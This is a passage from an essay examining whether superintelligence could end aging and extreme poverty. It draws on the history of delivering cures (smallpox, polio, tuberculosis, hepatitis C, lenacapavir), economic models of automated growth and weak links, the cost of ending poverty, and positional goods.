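A poor record from 2020's AI is weak evidence that a superintelligence would pick bad targets or fail to understand aging, just as the chess programs of the 1970s were a poor guide to those of the 1990s. The timeline of rentosertib's development is more informative, because the length of several steps didn't depend on who had designed the drug. A 52-week trial of a superintelligence's drug would also last 52 weeks, unless the superintelligence found a faster test that regulators accepted. A superintelligence that never chose a bad drug would greatly increase the number of treatments that reach patients, but under the present trial system, the first would still take years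 to arrive.

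## The history of diseases that could already be prevented or cured

A treatment that passes its trials still has to reach patients, which is the last of the six steps from superintelligence to an end to aging. There is more historical evidence about this step than about the others, because people have had vaccines and cures for several terrible diseases for decades. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but polio still paralyses children 71 years after the first vaccine, and tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year although antibiotics cure most patients who get them.

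### Smallpox and polio

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox, a mild infection, and showed that he was then immune to smallpox. Although a vaccine now existed, smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, 184 years after Jenner's experiment.

Some of the delay was technical. Early smallpox vaccine spoiled quickly in the heat, and a freeze-dried version that could survive the tropics became widely available only in the 1950s. After that, the problem was mostly a lack of money and organisation. The WHO adopted eradication as a goal in 1959 but began a serious campaign only in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War.

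The virus also had several weaknesses. It caused a conspicuous rash, nobody carried it for years without symptoms, and no animal harboured it. Health workers could find each patient, vaccinate the people nearby and stop an outbreak without vaccinating the whole country.

Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a town before a doctor sees a case. Campaigns therefore have to reach nearly every child several times. When the global eradication campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year, and the target date for eradication was 2000. The campaign has since cut cases by more than 99 percent and wiped out two of the three types of wild virus. The third survives in Pakistan and Afghanistan, where cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. The oral vaccine also contains a weakened live virus, which can mutate and cause outbreaks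 where few children are immune.

The oral polio vaccine costs less than 25 cents a dose, so price explains little of the failure to eradicate the disease. Distrust and war explain more. In 2003 some states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating because of rumours that the vaccine would make girls infertile, and the virus spread from Nigeria to many other countries. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan as part of its search for Osama bin Laden, which gave parents there some reason to suspect vaccinators of spying. Militants in Pakistan have banned vaccinators from some areas and murdered many of them.

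### Tuberculosis

Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis (TB) with combinations of antibiotics since the 1950s, but it is still the leading cause of death from a single infectious agent. Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) gives the WHO's latest estimates, including 8.4 million people diagnosed.

Doctors found 79 percent of the people who fell ill with tuberculosis (TB). Treatment succeeds in about 88 percent of cases, according to UN News (2025). Together, these figures suggest that roughly 70 percent of people who get TB are found and successfully treated. A perfect drug would raise that to 79 percent if doctors found no more patients than they do now. Finding everyone and giving them today's drugs would raise it to 88 percent. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different years and treatment succeeds less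 often in drug-resistant cases, but it suggests that the world would gain more from better delivery than from a better cure.

Tuberculosis patients are hard to find partly because the infection often causes no symptoms. About a quarter of the world's people carry the bacterium, and only a fraction of them ever develop symptoms, according to Ahram Online's *Global tuberculosis diagnoses rise to a record, but deaths fall, WHO reports* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026) reported that in a national survey in India, nearly half of people with the active disease had no symptoms. Those who do feel ill may put off going to a clinic because they can't afford the journey or the lost wages. Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, quotes a description of such household costs as "a major barrier".

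Tuberculosis bacteria can also evolve resistance to drugs. The standard treatment lasts about six months, and interrupted or badly chosen treatment helps resistant strains spread. In 2025, about 370,000 people developed TB resistant to rifampicin, one of the main drugs, and only 42 percent of them received treatment for it.

Poverty is another reason curable diseases persist. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) lists undernutrition among the main risk factors for tuberculosis, along with HIV, diabetes, smoking and alcohol. In a trial in India, Anurag Bhargava and colleagues gave monthly food parcels to some families of TB patients, a measure that required no new scientific discovery. Those families had 39 percent fewer new cases than families who didn't receive the parcels.

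Tuberculosis programmes in low- and middle-income countries had $6.6 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before but far below the $22 billion annual target for 2027, according to allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026). Foreign aid fell, but the countries' own spending rose by more in total, though not necessarily in the places that lost the most aid. The title of WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) emphasises the rise in domestic spending. The WHO had earlier warned that long-term aid cuts could cause up to two million extra deaths between 2025 and 2035, according to MedicalBrief.

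The rate of new cases fell by 14 percent between 2015 and 2025, short of the goal of 50 percent. At that pace, the world would reach the 2025 goal in about 2061.

### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a better test of what happens after a highly effective new drug appears. The virus slowly damages the liver, often for decades before the patient notices symptoms. American regulators approved sofosbuvir in December 2013, and combinations that include drugs of this kind now cure more than 95 percent of patients in about 8 to 12 weeks.

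Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course of its hepatitis C pills in the United States. Researchers estimated that the pills could be made for around $100. Generic versions later became available for less than that in some countries, but by the end of 2022 health services had diagnosed only 36 percent of people with chronic hepatitis C and treated about 20 percent, according to the WHO. The disease killed around 240,000 people that year.

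Egypt did much better than the United States at treating hepatitis C. It once had one of the highest infection rates in the world, largely because an earlier public health campaign against a parasitic worm had reused needles. Egypt had far less money per person than the United States, but its government decided to find and treat everyone with the virus. It negotiated a large discount on the same medicine, then bought cheap local generics, screened about 50 million people in 2018 and 2019, and treated more than four million. In the United States, only about a third of the people found to have the virus between 2013 and 2022 had a recorded cure or natural recovery. Many insurers had refused to pay until a patient's liver was badly scarred, or until the patient had stopped drinking or using drugs.

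### Lenacapavir, 2025–2026

The newest case is lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught the virus. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025.

IBTimes UK's *'The Science Has Done Its Part'* (2026) reported that just over 50,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, by the end of June 2026, and that first doses had passed 189,000 by November. Generic versions should cost about $55 per person in eligible countries, including $40 for the injections. The Global Fund pays for much of the treatment of AIDS, TB and malaria in poor countries. Its *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced supplies for Zambia and Uganda on 25 November, 17 months after the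 US approved the drug. According to HealthStat.gr's *HIV* (2026), the Fund plans to supply four times as much lenacapavir in 2027 as in 2026. The Fund and the US government want to reach at least three million people by the end of 2028.

Lenacapavir is reaching poorer countries much faster than the last great advance against HIV did. Combination treatment began saving lives in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving it. Gilead licensed generic manufacturers to make lenacapavir before the drug had American approval, and donors helped pay for the first batches. So delivery can speed up without AI when a company and its critics have already argued about access once.

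But demand has exceeded supply, and other HIV prevention has shrunk. International aid for HIV fell by 18 percent in 2025. In the countries that reported figures, about 446,000 fewer people received preventive pills than in 2024. That drop is more than twice the number of people who have started lenacapavir. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) describes new infections as declining, "but not quickly enough".

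The drug is now a small part of the cost of HIV programmes. Supplying it to three million people at $55 each would cost $165 million, less than 1 percent of the $17.6 billion available for HIV programmes in poorer countries in 2025. That money also has to pay for nurses, laboratories and outreach workers. About 8.9 million people with HIV were not being treated at the end of 2025, and stigma and hostile laws keep some of them away from clinics that could treat them.

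Zambia's HIV programmes had been getting an estimated $367 million a year from the United States, according to IBTimes Australia's *World AIDS Day 2026* (2026). The head of the country's AIDS council said Zambia had already met the UN's targets for diagnosis, treatment and viral suppression when the funding was halted.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will run into delays of this kind in nearly every field. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a technology helps or harms people when they use it, not when somebody invents it, and that many steps separate invention from use. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly.

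They divide the chain into four stages. Researchers develop a new ability, companies turn it into a useful product, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of it. Each stage can move only so fast, and the last is the least predictable because it requires many people to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems with keeping it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan put the timescale at decades.

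"Normal" is slightly misleading here, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly. Their view is closer to outcome 2, reached slowly, than to outcome 1. They also distinguish making a tool available from people using it. They found that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day, even though the models had been available for almost a year.

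Hospitals can adopt AI quickly without it having the effect people expect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

The thesis is strongest for technologies that leave institutions in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't overcome the limits on its influence by redesigning itself, because those limits lie outside the AI. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself, as it would in a singularity. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts much of what they write about slow adoption in safety-critical fields but says AI may change what it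 means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, the histories of electricity and vaccines may be poor guides to AI.

### How fast can a medicine spread?

Amodei argues that medicine is an exception to the usual slow adoption of new technology, writing that people "generally" use a drug once it exists. He contrasts this with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but ran into regulation and public fear. He guesses that about half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

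No previous medical product had reached so many people as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that within a year of the first vaccinations, about 56 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose and the vaccines had prevented at least 14 million deaths. But fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, when rich countries were already offering third doses. Millions of people in rich countries also refused a free vaccine.

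Nine years after approval, hepatitis C drugs had reached about 20 percent of patients worldwide. Amodei's guess of 50 percent in the poorest countries within a decade is therefore well above the record of the best new cure of the 2010s, though it's not absurd compared with COVID. His claim that people use medicines once they exist seems about right for those with good insurance or a determined government. He acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that many existing treatments have never reached everyone.

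The COVID vaccines spread faster because the governments that could pay for them were frightened for their own citizens. It also helped that nearly every adult was eligible, so nobody had to search for hidden patients, and that the first course was one or two injections.

A treatment for aging would share some of these advantages. Everybody ages, so doctors wouldn't have to find the patients, and the politicians and executives who control the money would want the treatment for themselves. Aging also isn't contagious, so the treatment would work without reaching everyone. But for the same reason, rich countries would have less to gain from treating people in poor ones. And if people needed a new dose every few months for life, they would depend on clinics and funding continuing without interruption, as people with HIV do now.

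### Which delays could a superintelligence remove?

An optimist can reply that all these delays result from a shortage of intelligence. A superintelligence could make drugs for pennies, plan every delivery and answer every worried parent's questions. The table applies that reply to the causes of delay in the cases above.

| Cause of delay | Example | What a superintelligence could do | Who could still say no |
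|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden infection | TB without symptoms | Invent cheap, quick tests for everyone | People who don't want to be tested |
| Resistance | TB that rifampicin can't cure | Design new drugs and shorter courses | Patients who stop taking them |
| Too few staff and clinics | HIV care in poor countries | Run supply chains, advise nurses, direct robots | Governments that won't let it operate |
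| High prices | Sofosbuvir in 2014 | Make drugs cheaply and invent rival ones | Patent holders, and governments that enforce patents |
| Aid cuts | HIV prevention in 2025 | Make treatment cheap enough to need no aid | Donors, where treatment still costs too much |
| Distrust | Polio vaccine in Nigeria | Explain the evidence patiently | Anyone who distrusts the AI or its owner |
| War and bans | Polio in Afghanistan | Suggest truces, or treatments needing fewer visits | Armed groups and rulers |

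The first three rows are mostly technical, and the optimist is probably right about them. Amodei gives the example of malaria, where a one-time vaccine would be much easier to deliver than drugs needed after every infection. He also mentions altering the mosquitoes that carry the parasite, which would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of separate treatments. That would get around the shortage of nurses, though a government or its neighbours might refuse to allow the mosquitoes' release.

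Cheaper manufacturing doesn't always lower a drug's price. Sofosbuvir was already cheap to make when it sold for $84,000 in the United States, so making it more cheaply would hardly have changed the American price. Lenacapavir has an American list price of about $28,000 a year, roughly 700 times the price of the generic injections. Gilead's licence covers 120 countries but excludes several where the company tested the drug, including Brazil and Peru. A superintelligence could push prices down by inventing a competing drug, but its owner might not want one if it also owned the patent on the existing drug.

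Cheap production would help more where programmes depend on foreign aid. If HIV prevention cost a dollar per person, including tests and nurses, Zambia could pay for it even if the United States stopped its funding. Abundance can take away a foreign donor's power to stop a programme, but the country's own rulers could still stop it.

AI's ability to persuade people is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Accepting a safe vaccine is usually in a person's interest, so their prediction doesn't rule out an AI that is extremely good at encouraging vaccination. Many hesitant parents have never had a long talk with a doctor who speaks their language, and an AI could talk with each of them at length in that language. Amodei considers it wrong to coerce people, and he suspects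 that refusal will mostly fade because people tend to adopt useful health technologies when they can choose.

Good answers only help if people trust whoever gives them. A father who remembers the CIA's fake vaccinators may, with some reason, trust an American company's AI even less than he trusts a local nurse. An AI so persuasive that nobody could refuse it would raise vaccination rates, but it would be strange to call people's agreement consent.

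Wars and bans on vaccination have even less to do with a lack of understanding. In September 2024, Israel and Hamas agreed to pause fighting in parts of Gaza, and health workers vaccinated more than half a million children against polio. A better mediator might arrange more such pauses. But a commander who keeps vaccinators out because he fears spies or wants something in return may already know what polio does. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will give them.

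Some people who expect superintelligence doubt that today's ministries, patents and aid budgets would survive it. They may be right, in which case delivering treatments would depend on whatever replaced them. An AI powerful enough to override every government that blocks a treatment could also withhold that treatment from anyone the AI or its owner chose.

### Cures that come with their own experts

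The supply of experts to deliver these earlier cures was limited, which is the main reason not to assume the future will repeat this history. The smallpox campaign in India needed more than 100,000 workers to search from house to house. Egypt had to train doctors to treat hepatitis C. A superintelligence could provide a specialist's advice in every village, and robots might eventually do much of the physical work.

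India's TB programme, whose workers carry AI-compatible handheld X-ray machines, is an early, partial example of this. According to Hindustan Times, the campaign screened more than 280 million people between December 2024 and March 2026 and recorded over 3.9 million TB patients, nearly 1.3 million of whom had no symptoms. Many of the patients with symptoms would have gone to a clinic eventually, but most of those without symptoms probably wouldn't have gone until they became ill. It's too early to tell how much this will reduce deaths, or how much of the credit belongs to AI rather than the workers.

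Extra labour would probably help a great deal with TB and hepatitis C, where health services have missed millions of patients who would accept a cure. It would help less with the last cases of polio. Pakistan already sends about 400,000 vaccinators door to door in each national campaign, and the children they miss are mostly in places too dangerous to visit or in families that turn them away.

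## Economic models of abundance and poverty

Existing cures don't reach everyone, partly because patients, clinics and governments are poor. Economists disagree widely about how much AI would change that. One well-known estimate is that AI would add about 1 percent to American output over a decade, while in others, automated factories could double their output every year. Even very fast growth might not help the poorest people, because that depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners share the gains.

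### Machines that build more machines

Doubling the number of machines in a factory doesn't usually double its output, because it also needs more workers to run them. People take about 20 years to grow up and train, so the supply of workers has always limited how fast an economy can grow. AI that could do nearly all human work, with robots for the physical part, would remove that limit. Robots could build factories that make more robots and chips, and each round would start with more of all three than the last.

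*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this an industrial explosion. It is a separate claim from the one that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, because machines could multiply in this way without any new inventions.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used official statistics to estimate how fast an economy could grow with AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other, which show roughly how much steel and electricity it takes to make a machine tool, for example. Binder assumed that robots and chips did all the work, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself using 2017 production methods. In the model, output doubled about every year, or in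 somewhat less than two years with construction delays included.

Cheap machine labour is one reason the figure is so high. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing workers paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. The other is reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories are little use without extra workers. An automated economy could reinvest far more. If it reinvested half its output, it would still double every 20 months, compared with about every 23 years at 3 percent growth.

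The explosion would start slowly, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Physical goods might even become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. That would hurt poor people, who would face higher prices before they saw any benefits.

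Chip production could also slow progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, and eventually uses robots to build more chips. Training a new model takes about three months, but building a new chip factory takes years. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result, because the next doubling then takes less time. The paper puts the chance of that at about 50 percent for software alone and 90 percent with all three loops. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a longer account of Binder's model, thought chip production might be the main bottleneck but probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth.

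The arithmetic of a self-copying economy is sound, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But Binder assumes that AI can do every job the industrial sector needs. His figure is an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, so it can't help us judge whether or when full automation will come.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians, playing for as many minutes, as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers have become many times more productive since then, and their pay has risen. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods such as radios. Nursing, teaching and childcare have the same problem.

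As a country gets better at making some things, it tends to spend a growing share of its income on the things it hasn't got better at making. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The slow-improving sectors then increasingly influence the growth rate of the whole economy.

### Why unlimited AI might only double output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of growth around a related idea. They treat tasks as links in a chain, where a very strong link can't make up for a weak one. With two kinds of work, *X* and *Z*, the standard formula for total output *Y* is

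*Y* = (*aX*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*)*Z*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *a* sets the importance of *X*, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. If *a* and σ are both one half, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1/(0.5/*X* + 0.5/*Z*)

Let *X* be work that AI can do, such as writing and coding, and *Z* be work that still needs people, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a patient with dementia. Suppose output is 1/(0.5/*X* + 0.5/*Z*). If both start at 1, output is 1. If *Z* stays at 1 and AI raises *X* to 10, output rises to 1.82, and if *X* reaches 100, output is 1.98. As *X* grows without limit, 0.5/*X* approaches zero and output approaches 2*Z*, which is only double its starting level.

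The ceiling depends heavily on σ. The table shows how many times larger the economy would become if machines did unlimited amounts of some tasks and nothing else changed. Software is about 2 percent of American output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely by computer, at about a third.

| σ | Software (2 percent of output) | All cognitive work (33 percent) | Nearly everything (95 percent) |
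|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily businesses swap machines for workers. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power had been a good substitute for everything else, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that could do only certain jobs, but weaker evidence about AI that can take over new kinds of work.

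Software development is a present-day example of a weak link. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. If *X* is coding and rises to 2.8 while *Z* stays at 1, the formula gives 47 percent more output. The actual increase of 30 percent would fit if coding were a little over a third of the work of producing a release, and most of the rest were deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. The fit is only suggestive, because 180 percent was the largest effect and some of the new code may belong to products that haven't been released yet.

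### When the ceiling disappears

The ceiling of 2*Z* rises with *Z*, which can grow if people change jobs. Suppose half of all workers produced *X* before AI took it over. If they all switch to *Z* and are as productive as the people already there, *Z* doubles and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. The table leaves this out because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. That's reasonable for the first few years, since a tax lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, but probably too pessimistic for the long run. Binder makes the same point about factories. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

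The ceiling disappears when AI and robots can also make *Z*. Multiplying both *X* and *Z* by ten multiplies output by ten, and in the formula this step can be repeated without limit.

Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for both of these changes, as well as for AI that helps invent better machines. If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, American growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, though in reality something outside the model would stop the growth first.

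That explosion requires machines to take over essentially every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do even 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The numbers are less reliable than the logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate, task by task, how quickly industries had automated in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business since 1950. If the real pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. They label the paper preliminary.

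Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13 percent as the paper's fastest growth rate for 2040, presumably from a revised version. The blogger heard Jones speak and found much of the talk sensible, but expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040 as a result. They therefore disagree partly about when machines will be able to do the remaining work, and an economic model has to take that timing as an input.

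Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the difference between the two camps. Economists can expect slow growth without thinking AI is weak. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones readily accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the harms may come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

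The two camps also measure growth differently. Binder counts physical output, such as tonnes of steel, while Jones and Tonetti use gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods and services at their prices. Factories could double their output every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because manufactured goods would become so cheap that they added little to GDP, and most spending would go to services performed by humans. Physical output is the more relevant measure for a family without clean water or a solid roof.

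### What ending extreme poverty would cost

About 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. In *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025), Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used household surveys from 23 countries, home to about half of the world's poorest people, to estimate the cost of lifting nearly all of them above the line with cash payments. Extended worldwide, their estimate is roughly $350 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of world output. Governments spent more than seven times that on their armed forces in 2024.

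Most of the $350 billion would be needed only because governments don't know exactly who is poor or how poor they are. In total, poor people fall short of the poverty line by less than a fifth of that amount. The rest would go to people who aren't poor or would give poor people more than they need. AI could help by estimating each household's needs from phone records or satellite images, as some aid programmes already do. The simplest alternative, an equal payment to everyone in these countries, would cost about five times the $350 billion, which is still less than 2 percent of world output.

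Ending extreme poverty would cost 0.3 percent of world output. At ordinary rates of growth, output rises by that much in about five weeks, and in an economy that doubled every year, it would take less than two days. The world could already afford to end extreme poverty, so becoming a thousand times richer would only make the cost a smaller share of output. Money alone also isn't enough where a war has closed the banks and markets.

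Optimists can fairly reply that growth has done much more for the poor than transfers. The number of people below the $3-a-day poverty line has fallen since 1990, when it was about 2.3 billion, mostly because China, India and other Asian countries got richer, not because rich countries sent them money. But that growth reached poor people largely through better-paid work, which full automation would eliminate.

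### Who gains once labour earns little

Automating every task would remove the limit on economic output, but it would also remove most people's source of income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do some of the tasks, their work stays valuable and nearly all income eventually goes to workers. If machines can do everything, the share of income going to the owners of capital, such as robots and factories, rises to 100 percent.

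Suppose labour's share of income falls from 65 percent, about its postwar average in American business, to 5 percent while output grows tenfold. Workers' total income then falls from 65 percent of today's output to 50 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that, without redistribution, most income in such an economy would come from rents on capital and land, and points out that ownership of these is already much more unequal than income. Most people own too little to live on such rents, and they would no longer be able to catch up by working hard.

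A small tax could fix this. In the same example, the owners receive 9.5 times today's total output, so a 5 percent tax on their income would raise nearly half of today's output. The government could also own some of the machines and pay out the profits. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue.

It is less clear whether governments would share the wealth. Binder argues that rulers have had to treat citizens reasonably well because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that machines could replace citizens in both roles. He compares the result to oil states whose rulers can ignore their people. Alaska and Norway show that this isn't inevitable, but both already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived. A country that waited until most of its people had no economic power might find it much harder to start sharing.

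The problem is worse between countries, because taxes are national and Zambia can't tax robots in Texas. Poor countries have usually begun to grow richer by making clothes and other simple goods with cheap labour, and robots could undercut them. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $1.14 an hour, before electricity and repairs. That is roughly double the minimum wage that Bangladesh set for garment workers in 2023, but robots are likely to keep getting cheaper.

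Cheaper goods would help even without transfers. If the price of everything a person buys fell by a third, someone living on $2 a day could buy as much as someone on $3 can now. But most of the world's poorest people live in the countryside, and many of them sell crops. If automated farms elsewhere made food very cheap, a labourer in a city would be better off, but a farmer with two acres of maize might lose most of her income. She would need a transfer, a different job, or cheap machines of her own.

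### What stays scarce

Ending extreme poverty is a far smaller goal than post-scarcity. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks that increase, between three and four doublings, would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. His estimate leaves out new things people would want once production was cheap, such as custom-built mansions.

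Raw materials probably wouldn't stop this. Mining is only about 1 percent of the output of Binder's automated economy, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception because its cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would still double in closer to two years than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and aluminium. Plentiful materials can still cost money, though, and somebody will own the best deposits.

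Energy use has more room to grow than most people think. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human energy use equals only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and collecting the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the world's oceans or deserts could increase that use a hundredfold. But energy can still run short at a particular time and place. Solar panels that produce twice what a town needs in a year can't power its hospital on a winter night unless the town has stored energy or can bring it in from elsewhere.

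Waste heat would also limit growth on Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. That is about 5,000 times present energy use, and an economy whose energy use doubled every year would get there in a little over 12 years. Explosive growth on Earth could therefore last only briefly, unless industry moved into space or found ways to produce more with the same energy.

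Human attention would stay scarce too. Even if machines performed as well as people, some parents would want a human babysitter and some patients a human nurse. By Baumol's logic, these services would cost far more than manufactured goods, at least as long as people had other well-paid work or enough income not to need a job. Goods valued for the status they confer would also stay scarce.

Land is the clearest physical exception to post-scarcity. Earth has about 1.3 hectares of habitable land per person, including farms and forests. Robots could build taller towers and perhaps floating cities, and better transport would make distant places more useful, but neither could give everyone a house on the same beach. As manufactured goods became cheaper, people would have more money left to bid against each other for good locations. Rents there might rise, and a family that owned every machine it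 wanted could still be unable to afford a home near its relatives.

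## Status, conflict, death and meaning in a world of plenty

A house near one's relatives is one of the things that robots can't supply to everyone. Even if a superintelligence had solved medicine and manufacturing, and the results were almost free everywhere, people would still want others to admire them, governments could still go to war, and accidents would still kill. Some people might also wonder what to do all day. Some of these problems would remain for at least some people no matter how much we knew, while others might disappear if people changed their own desires. People disagree about whether a few of them are problems at all.

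### Why doubling every income changes nobody's rank

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better than others. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant the wider category of scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include paintings by Old Masters, leadership jobs and "undiscovered" tourist destinations, which lose their appeal once enough tourists find them.

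Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla earn $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000 a year, and all three want the only house on a beach. Carla can outbid the others. If every income doubles, Ana can buy a better car, but Carla can still outbid her for the house, and its price will probably double too. Multiplying all incomes by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. No policy could raise everyone's rank, because the ranks of *n* people always total *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With three people the total is 6, so anyone who rises a place pushes somebody else down.

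Hirsch thought competition for such goods was wasteful as well as frustrating. When more people want the same few leadership jobs, for instance, they spend longer in education to qualify, but the number of jobs doesn't grow. The title of Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) sums up the problem. Hirsch also expected growth to make the problem worse, since people who have enough food and clothing turn to things that growth can't multiply.

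Technology could get around some of this scarcity. Routledge, Hirsch's publisher, gives a Rembrandt as an example of something technological progress can't make less scarce. A machine that copied the painting atom by atom would satisfy everyone who wanted to look at it, but not a collector who wanted the canvas Rembrandt touched.

The best reply to Hirsch is that people can compete in many separate rankings. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that envy does less harm in a society where people judge themselves by many different standards and don't agree on which matters most. A mediocre earner may be the best fiddler in the village. People with plenty of free time could join many groups. If someone joins ten groups of 20 people, each for a different activity, and has the same chance as every other member of being the best, the probability of being the best in at least one is 1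 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 groups, it is 92 percent.

That reply works well for people who want to be good at something among friends, but less well for anyone who wants to be president or who loves someone who loves another person. Talent is also uneven, so some people would win in several groups and others in none. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) accepts that some goods are always scarce but finds Hirsch "needlessly gloomy". That criticism seems fair when the complaint is that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, which is a much smaller problem than hunger.

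### Does a richer society become a happier one?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. A simple formula shows how both could be true:

happiness = *a* + *b* × ln(own income) + *c* × ln(own income ÷ average income)

If one person's income doubles, both income terms rise. If everyone's doubles, the last term stays the same, and happiness rises only if *b* is above zero. Easterlin's finding suggests that *b* is close to zero, at least once people have escaped poverty. Shaharit likewise says that extra income makes a big difference to people struggling to meet their physical needs.

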